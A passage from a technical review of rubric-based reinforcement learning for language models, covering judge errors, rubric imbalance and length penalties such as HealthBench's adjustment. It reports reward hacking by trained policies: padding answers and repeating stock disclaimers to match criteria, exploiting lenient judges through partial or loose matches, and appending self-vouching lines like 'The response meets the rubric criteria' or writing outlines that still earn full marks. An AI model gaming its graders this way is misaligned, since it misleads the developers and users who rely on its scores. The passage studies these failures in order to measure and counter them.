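Mahmoud and colleagues tested how training on such rubrics changes a model's answers. They took their rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models, and used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for five passes through the data, sampling 16 answers per prompt and limiting each to 2,000 tokens.

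The main result comes from a medical run with a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation they used a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria, so errors by the training judge should explain only a small part of what followed. (Other runs used a weaker judge, whose mistakes are the subject of the next section.)

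The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on 8.

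Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness, the quality closest to recall, improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each of the three judges also preferred the untrained model.

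The effect was weaker in science. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.4 rated the trained science model's overall quality only 0.31 points below the untrained model's, and the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons.

The effect was also weaker when the researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24. This may be because the answers to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The researchers note that the weaker effect fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics cannot have affected the ratings, because the model was trained with RubricHub rubrics and the ratings used no rubric.

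Ryu and colleagues, at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, found a stronger reversal with the same starting model, the same medical prompts and a different training judge. Training raised rubric recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but lowered precision, the share of sentence-sized units in a response that were both necessary and correct, from 46.6% to 25.5%. In comparisons judged without the rubric, the trained model beat the untrained one only 3.1% of the time. In science, it won 38.6% of comparisons, close to the Scale AI result.

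In one of their examples, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers, signs off as "Qwen", and then starts again under a new heading, repeating this several times. It recommends the antihistamine cetirizine in four lists. The repeated answers also add a few new items, such as nasal sprays, air filters and another drug. Each new item might match a criterion, and a recall reward does not penalize the repetition.

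### Which criteria the policy learned to meet

To see where the extra reward came from, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts by what the judge must check. The table gives each group's share of the total weight and how much of that share the answers earned.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
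| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
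| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

(The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. The published subtotal for absence criteria is about two points higher than its two rows imply, but the decline is similar either way.)

The gain on presence criteria added about 13 percentage points to the reward, while the decline on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. The incentive to avoid violations was weak, because even if the policy had gone on to violate every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of what it gained.

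Scores rose most on the criteria for safety disclaimers. A criterion such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider applies to almost any medical question, so the policy can meet it with the same sentence every time. Disclaimers made up 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain. The panel's safety rating fell slightly over the same training run. Criteria that require specific facts are harder to meet with a stock sentence, and scores on them rose by only 12.5 points.

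HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. The trained model's answers showed the same pattern there. They satisfied 49.3% of the presence criteria, up from 40.6%, and 70.9% of the absence criteria, almost unchanged from 71.2%.

### Absence criteria as partial precision

Absence criteria are the only part of these rewards that can make an extra statement costly. Suppose a statement has probability $p$ of meeting a new presence criterion of weight $w$, and probability $q$ of violating an absence criterion of weight $v$ that the answer has so far met. It raises the expected reward when

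$$pw > qv$$

This resembles the fixed penalty for errors discussed earlier, but that penalty applies to every error, whereas $q$ is zero for any fault that no criterion describes. Under the grading instructions for *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, the judge deducts points only if the answer matches a fault that a criterion describes. A false statement of any other kind loses no points, and neither does a true but unnecessary one.

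A general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", covers errors that nobody foresaw, provided the judge notices them. But an answer loses the criterion's points at the first error, so $q$ is zero for every later error, and an answer with ten false statements scores the same as an answer with one. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group contain an error, the policy learns nothing from the criterion.

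This probably explains why simple repairs did little in Ryu and colleagues' experiments. One repair raised the weights of the absence criteria. Another added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct. A third, OnlineRubrics, wrote new criteria at each training step by comparing the policy's current answers with the untrained model's.

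| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Original rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria at every step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |

None of the changes brought precision close to its original level. With the two general criteria, the answers met 34.0% of the absence criteria, compared with 40.4% before training and 37.2% after training on the original rubric. The answer lengths also suggest that little kept the policy from writing long answers. They average about 9,000, probably in characters, which would be close to the most that fits into the 2,000 tokens allowed in training.

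Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics. The trained model scored 37.2% on a HealthBench sample whether or not the rubrics included them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were too vague to penalize much, because writing good ones requires predicting a model's most common or serious mistakes. The test may also have missed a benefit, since HealthBench gives most of its weight to presence criteria.

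### How far the evidence goes

The Scale AI study does not prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and made more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). Absence criteria had no such relationship with length. The researchers present these findings as correlations within a single training run. They could run only one random seed per configuration, though the similar result from KAIST and Carnegie Mellon makes a chance outcome unlikely. Another possible explanation is the way the reward combines the criteria, which a later section discusses.

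The judges are a more serious limitation, because the instructions they received without the rubric favored shorter answers. The scale for factual correctness counted errors: one or two earned a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. An answer that triples in length with the same share of incorrect claims has three times as many errors and gets a lower rating. This may well have happened, since the correlation between meeting presence criteria and the *share* of incorrect claims was almost exactly zero. The instructions also told the judges to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to one that lists many items and gets several wrong.

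Counting errors is a defensible way to grade medical advice, where each false claim can do harm. But it means the 0.85 drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers more than careless ones. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main comparisons, so their result is not an independent check of this.

The Scale AI researchers compared the panel with medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer meets a given criterion. The panel members scored about 80% on F1 averaged over "met" and "not met". Nobody asked doctors or patients which of the two models' answers they preferred.

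### Cases where rubric training helped

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had machine learning experts compare them with the original model's plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of their annotations, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They noted that the original plans were simpler but often vague or in conflict with explicit constraints, while the trained model's plans often included more rigorous evaluations. So the experts wanted at least some of the content that training added.

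The models that Gunjal and colleagues trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best one scored 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings. The one trained on a plain weighted sum gained less but still beat the untrained model. Padding cannot explain these gains, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for extra content.

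Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without the usual training for conversation, and compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B. GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics, chose the better answer. On general prompts, the win rate rose from 5.2% to 31.3% with first-draft rubrics, and to 39.7% with rubrics the researchers had refined by comparing pairs of excellent answers. Scale AI's starting model could already write usable answers, so it had less room to improve.

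In longer runs on health and finance questions, models trained on first-draft rubrics reached their best win rates early and then declined rapidly. Refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. A recall reward could produce this pattern if the policy first adds useful content that its answers lack, then runs out of useful additions and keeps adding anything that might match the rubric.

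## How judge errors reward trying everything

Extra statements can raise a recall reward even if the judge never makes a mistake, but only if they have some chance of matching a criterion. If the judge is lenient and sometimes credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, even a statement with no chance of a true match can raise the reward.

Suppose a rubric gives credit for a warning that the answer lacks, and the judge has a 5% chance of mistaking each added statement for the warning. If these errors are independent, the answer's chance of getting the credit is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%, after five added statements, and 64% after twenty. Failed attempts don't lower the reward, so the policy gains by adding more statements.

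A real judge's errors are correlated because it tends to misread similar sentences in the same way. Twenty similar statements may therefore be little more likely than one to earn credit by mistake. But consistent errors are easier for the model to learn, because the same kind of sentence earns the credit every time.

### How much of the new credit is mistaken

The first half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how often this happens. Besides GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini. They counted credit as wrong when the majority of their three-model panel disagreed with it. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. All seven judges they considered gave mistaken credit more often than they withheld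 deserved credit. This is partly because the answers met fewer than a third of the criteria, which left more chances to give credit by mistake.

During training, the researchers graded answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. Their exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge credits at one check but did not credit at the previous one:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

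| Training judge | Medicine | Science | Growth in answer length (medicine, science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 4.1×, 2.4× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend | 2.8×, 1.6× |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected most of the newly earned credit. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

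The rate can rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. An inconsistent judge will credit some criteria that it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the policy has not changed, and these chance credits make up more of the total as real improvement slows. The strong judge's rate may also include some of the panel's errors, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did.

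The weak judge also led to lower scores on HealthBench. The medical model trained with it improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Answers also grew longer under the weak judge than under the strong one, as we would expect if each extra statement was more likely to be credited by mistake.

The training reward did not reveal the decline, since it peaked at or near the last check in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities instead. They give the policy the rubric, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. A shrinking gap means that the policy writes more as it would if given the rubric. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the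 weak judge the gap stopped shrinking midway through training.

### Partial, implied and loosely related content

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types.

| Error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | The criterion asks for two things and the answer has one | 36.0% |
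| Takes implied content as stated | The answer recommends something but omits the required reason | 34.6% |
| Accepts a loose match | The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim | 29.4% |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The grading instructions already required both judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so a reminder is unlikely to help much. When judges make errors like these, a policy can earn credit by mentioning many topics without saying anything definite about them.

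More precise criteria leave less room for such errors. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write answers that earn full marks despite a serious defect, and another to revise the rubric until those answers lose marks. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. Each revised criterion must test a single requirement and state the facts needed to judge it. These rules directly address partial credit and loose matching. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method, and gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) also rewrites the rubric but leaves the judge unchanged,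 to stop it from passing agents that failed their tasks.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy can also earn credit by claiming to have met the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this from early experiments with Llama 4 Maverick, which added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. When asked for a party invitation with exactly five exclamation points, one trained model wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation points, and then rewrote the whole text again and again.

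The researchers trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on an F1 measure. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. The second catches a policy that keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. They report that the problem disappeared, but they published only a few example answers as evidence.

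The two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to their rubrics achieved much less. One likely reason is that He and colleagues rewarded an answer only when it met every criterion, so an answer could lose the whole reward for a single self-evaluation. In a weighted sum, a self-evaluation lowers the score by only a few points.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this exploit can inflate scores. They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then applied reinforcement learning on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. They had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore claims of correctness and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so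 the flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average.

One of these answers was supposed to derive a formula in physics. It stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and covered the full derivation, and it ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The exploit also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight sampled answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from empty ones.

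Before reinforcement learning, the second model had instead trained on answers it wrote itself, with the larger model supplying the probabilities it should have given to each next word. Only 1.7% of its answers contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the imitated answers had included claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. The comparison does not show how the stricter instructions would affect ordinary answers, because the judge regraded so few of them.

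In another run, the model wrote outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss the performance implications. This response received 30 out of 30 points. Regrading lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this kind of error "vacuous credit", meaning a high score for a criterion when the required information or action is absent.

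### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, several flaws in a judge affect the score at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test bed in which the researchers choose the flaw. One judge scores the answer by the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

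The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
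| Following instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

In both tasks, exploitation began sooner for features that were more common in good answers. Training on real quality makes such a feature more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Two runs showed no exploitation, and the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

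This matters for recall rewards because longer answers also tend to meet more criteria. If the pattern holds for length, a judge's bias toward long answers should be among the first flaws a policy exploits. This is an inference. Wang and colleagues did not test length, and they had only three runs per task.

A bonus could do as much damage even when the policy was slow to discover it. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. An artificial bonus of this size probably creates a stronger incentive than most natural biases, although the policy found the features in the same order with bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0.

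### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Developers often use a cheap judge because training needs so many verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. It used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, only to score test answers every 20 steps. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Almost all of the training judge's errors were in the model's favor. In the 8B and 4B models' final answers, it rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the stronger judge accepted, and wrongly credited 35% to 54%.

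Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can meet on every prompt with the same template. Because these criteria are sometimes left out, the template earns credit for them only some of the time.

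The table gives averages for the 8B model over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: overclaimed | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
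| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain less from dropout. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

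The medical gains are uncertain because most settings had only one run. With half the criteria dropped, a 4B model scored 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, but a repeat scored 23.1%, no better than without dropout. The science gains are larger and appeared at all three model sizes.

Yang and colleagues also show why the method has limited effect on answers that try everything. Dropout only rescales the average advantage, and it adds the most noise to answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. An answer that earns a little credit on many criteria gets a steadier reward. Extra statements are still not penalized, whichever criteria remain.

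### What a different metric would change

A precision term penalizes failed attempts. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and an answer has five statements that each meet a different one. Recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Adding twenty irrelevant statements, each with a 5% chance of being credited by mistake, produces about one more match on average. Recall rises to about 0.6, but F1 falls to about 0.34. By the F/2 rule, such a statement is worth adding only while F1 is below 0.10.

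This protection is weaker for long rubrics, because a statement can earn mistaken credit on any criterion the answer has not met. The medical rubrics in the dropout experiments have about 30 criteria on average. If a statement has a 1% chance of being wrongly credited on each of 20 unmet criteria, it earns some credit by mistake 18% of the time. That is enough to justify adding it while F1 is below about 0.36.

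A precision term does little to deter an answer from claiming that it meets every criterion. If one sentence making that claim persuades the judge, the answer can earn full recall by adding a single statement. Counting each statement toward only one criterion would limit the gain, but to reject the claim outright, the judge must check whether the answer contains the required content.

The three common judge errors also remain under F1. The judge can give full credit to a short statement that meets only half of a compound requirement or is merely on the right topic. A policy might even gain more from credit for implied content, since leaving a point unstated avoids adding a statement that could lower precision. Reducing these errors requires a better judge or more precise criteria. The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B suggests, though, that a better judge does not make up for a missing precision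 term.

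## Length as a stand-in for precision

Counting an answer's characters or words is much easier than counting its statements, so evaluators have used length as a substitute for precision for more than twenty years. They either lower the score for extra text or ignore everything beyond a limit. Length works as a substitute to the extent that the extra text matches nothing the grader is looking for.

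### BLEU and the brevity penalty

Machine translation researchers first had to use length as a substitute for recall. In 2002, *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed an automatic score that measures the share of a translation's one- to four-word sequences that also appear in a human reference translation. A program could raise plain precision by repeating "the", so BLEU credits a sequence at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference.

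Recall was awkward because there were usually several references. Different translators choose different words for the same idea, and a program that used all of them would have high recall and write a bad translation. Without recall, though, a short fragment of correct words would score perfectly. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, $BP$:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

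Here $p_n$ is the precision for sequences of $n$ words, $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ is the length of the reference. If the reference has 20 words, BLEU gives a flawless 18-word fragment a score of 0.89 and a flawless 10-word fragment 0.37. Word F1 would give the shorter fragment 0.67, so BLEU penalizes omissions more heavily. Overlong translations need no separate penalty because the extra words lower precision.

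### ROUGE and the length limit

In 2004 Lin published ROUGE, a set of scores for automatic summaries. Its basic version measures recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matched } N\text{-word sequences in the references}}{\text{all } N\text{-word sequences in the references}}$$

A program could score well on recall by copying the whole document. Summarization contests prevented this with length limits, such as 665 bytes in 2004 and 100 words in several other years. Under a limit, a useless sentence takes up space that could have gone to one that might have matched the reference. As with a fixed number of answers, recall and precision then favor the same summary. But the score still doesn't reward a summary for being shorter than the limit. One that covers everything in 60 words scores no better than the same summary padded to 100.

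### Nuggets and a length allowance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of contests for search and question-answering systems. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for 2003, the organizers scored factual, list and definition questions separately. They used ordinary F1 for list questions because assessors can count the items in a list. An answer to a definition question such as "What is mold?" is free text and has no obvious units to count.

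Assessors listed short facts, called "nuggets", for each definition question and marked each one as vital or okay. Voorhees writes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that people agreed on the basic concepts well enough to make recall usable, but that precision was harder to compute. The organizers used length instead, which she calls "a crude approximation to concept precision", though good enough to correlate with people's opinions of the answers.

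If an answer contains $r$ of the $N$ vital nuggets and $a$ okay ones, the scores are

$$R = \frac{r}{N}, \qquad \text{allowance} = 100\,(r+a), \qquad P = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{allowance}}{\text{length}}\right)$$

with length in characters, not counting spaces. Suppose an answer of 1,000 characters has four of five vital nuggets and one okay nugget. Its allowance is 500 characters, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.8. The organizers combined the two using F-beta with a beta of 5, which gives 0.78. In 2004 they lowered beta to 3, which gives 0.75. F1 would be 0.62.

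Past the allowance, every 100 characters count as one statement, so the threshold derived earlier applies. Leaving okay nuggets aside, another 100 characters raise the score if their chance of containing a new vital nugget is above $F/26$ at a beta of 5, or $F/10$ at a beta of 3. For an answer scoring 0.5, the thresholds are about 2% and 5%. Under the allowance, returning whole documents did lower the score, but less than one might expect. A text of 10,000 characters with all five vital nuggets and no okay ones would score 0.58 at a beta of 5 and 0.34 at a beta of 3.

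### Training on word overlap

Developers later used these scores as rewards. In 2016, Google's translation researchers rewarded a model with the smaller of precision and recall over word sequences. They chose this over BLEU, which suits whole test sets better than single sentences because a sentence without a matching four-word sequence scores 0. Training raised BLEU for English-to-French by about a point, but human raters saw no improvement. In 2017, researchers at Salesforce trained a summarizer on ROUGE alone. It achieved the highest ROUGE scores of their models, but people found its summaries the least readable. Balancing precision and recall or limiting length does not help, because word overlap is a poor measure of readability.

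*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports better results with language models that could already write fluently. The reward, optimized with GRPO, was each answer's BLEU score against a single reference answer. On creative tasks, where one reference might seem most restrictive, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after this training, compared with 67.2 after training with a learned reward model and 60.4 after supervised training. The harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE, which resembles an F1 over word sequences, worked about as well as BLEU alone. Random rewards produced no meaningful gains on general instruction following, so the models did learn from the overlap score.

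One likely reason for the success is that a complete reference answer also shows how long an answer should be. Padding lowers BLEU's precision, and stopping early triggers the brevity penalty. A rubric doesn't show this, so anyone who wants to penalize length has to choose a target.

### OpenAI's charge for long health answers

OpenAI chose 2,000 characters. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers can use length to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. It now reports HealthBench scores as

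$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c \cdot \frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

where $s$ is the raw score out of 100, $\ell$ the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ the charge per 500 characters. Shorter answers receive a credit at the same rate. The charge differs among the main test and its three variants: Hard, which uses difficult conversations; Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on; and Professional, which uses clinicians' tasks.

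| Test | Charge per 500 characters | Credit for an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 on Professional with an average length of 2,775 characters. The length penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so the 775 extra characters lower the score by 2.3 points, to 38.4.

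OpenAI estimated the length penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the results. The penalties therefore approximate what a model gains by simply writing more, and do not directly measure how much the extra length inconveniences readers.

The adjustment considerably changes the ranking of OpenAI's models. The table combines HealthBench results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

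| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | **64.2** | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | **58.3** |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. Going by the raw scores, OpenAI's health answers have become worse since GPT-5.

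### What 500 more characters must earn

On HealthBench, another 500 characters raise the adjusted score only if they add more than 2.99 points to the unadjusted score. In the insulin rubric described earlier, the positive criteria total 22 points, so a 5-point criterion is worth 22.7 points out of 100. Adding a 500-character passage to meet that criterion is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 13%. As with a fixed penalty for errors, this threshold does not fall when the rest of the answer is poor. It is higher for rubrics with many criteria, because each criterion is then worth less.

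The threshold is also lower for shorter attempts. A 100-character sentence loses 0.6 points, so it needs a success rate of only 2.6%. The length penalty discourages long explanations much more than brief mentions, and a lenient judge may well give a brief mention full credit.

Still, length penalties of this size can offset the gains from a recall reward. In the medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training lengthened the answers to HealthBench prompts by 1,377 characters and raised the share of presence criteria met by 8.7 points. OpenAI's penalty for that much added text is 8.2 points. The adjusted score would probably have shown little or no improvement, which is closer to how judges rated the answers without a rubric.

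The credit for short answers can reward empty ones. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of AI models on healthcare tasks, applies the Professional adjustment to every grade before averaging and clips only the final average. An empty answer therefore gets the full credit in the table, minus any points the rubric deducts for omissions. Finished models rarely submit empty answers, so this hardly matters when evaluating them, but in training it could teach a weak policy to write nothing.

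### Adjusted scores from other laboratories

Anthropic used the same method in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It reports scores of 67.1% on HealthBench before the length adjustment and 57.8% after, and 73.4% before and 59.8% after on HealthBench Professional. The length penalties imply that answers averaged about 3,600 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on HealthBench Professional. Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge, so its scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

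The Korean company NAVER graded several models with the same judge, GPT-5-mini. Its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained from Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly on rubric rewards. The main results are unadjusted, but an appendix gives both versions for models answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
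|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

KMed-31B leads on Hard before the length adjustment but trails both proprietary models afterward. Its gain over Gemma falls from 18.9 points to 6.8 on Hard, and from 12.3 to 8.9 on Professional, where the length penalty is smaller. The adjustment also reverses the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on Professional.

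In a separate experiment, a model trained for 200 steps on the weighted sum of its rubric verdicts scored 56.19 on Hard before length adjustment and 3.82 after, which implies answers of about 8,700 characters. An empty answer could have had a higher adjusted score. However, a linear adjustment may be unreliable at such lengths, because the points a model can gain by writing more are limited while the penalty keeps growing. Beyond about 14,800 characters, even an answer with full marks on Hard would have an adjusted score below zero.

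### What a character count misses

The length adjustment gives a short false answer the same credit as a short true one. If a model tells a patient in one sentence to stop taking a necessary drug, the adjustment rewards it for being brief.

Some questions also need long answers. A clinician who asks for a complete discharge letter may need 4,000 characters, and HealthBench's rate would deduct 12 points for that length. When every model answers the same questions, the deduction affects them all and distorts the ranking less. In a training reward, however, the same deduction would push a policy to leave out necessary parts of the letter.

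Dense padding is harder to catch with a length penalty. A policy can replace sentences with lists of drug names, conditions and warnings, which give it more chances per character to match the rubric but are less useful to a patient. Character counts also vary by language. Chinese and Korean usually need fewer characters than English for the same content, so an answer in either language would receive a smaller length penalty.

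Shortening answers does not necessarily improve them, as an experiment described in a later section shows. A reward can distinguish a useful sentence from a useless one of the same length only by assessing the statements themselves, as the rewards in the next section do.

### Length penalties during training

Developers have also added length penalties to training rewards, and these reliably change how much models write. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), final answers grew rapidly without a penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew at a moderate pace and the answers were shorter. The researchers interpret the rapid growth as reward hacking, although they measured only length in this comparison, not quality.

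Whether responses drift longer or shorter depends on the rest of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three training setups. The full reward, which combined rubrics with a length penalty, kept response length steady. Without the penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. With ordinary GRPO on outcomes alone, they shrank almost to nothing.

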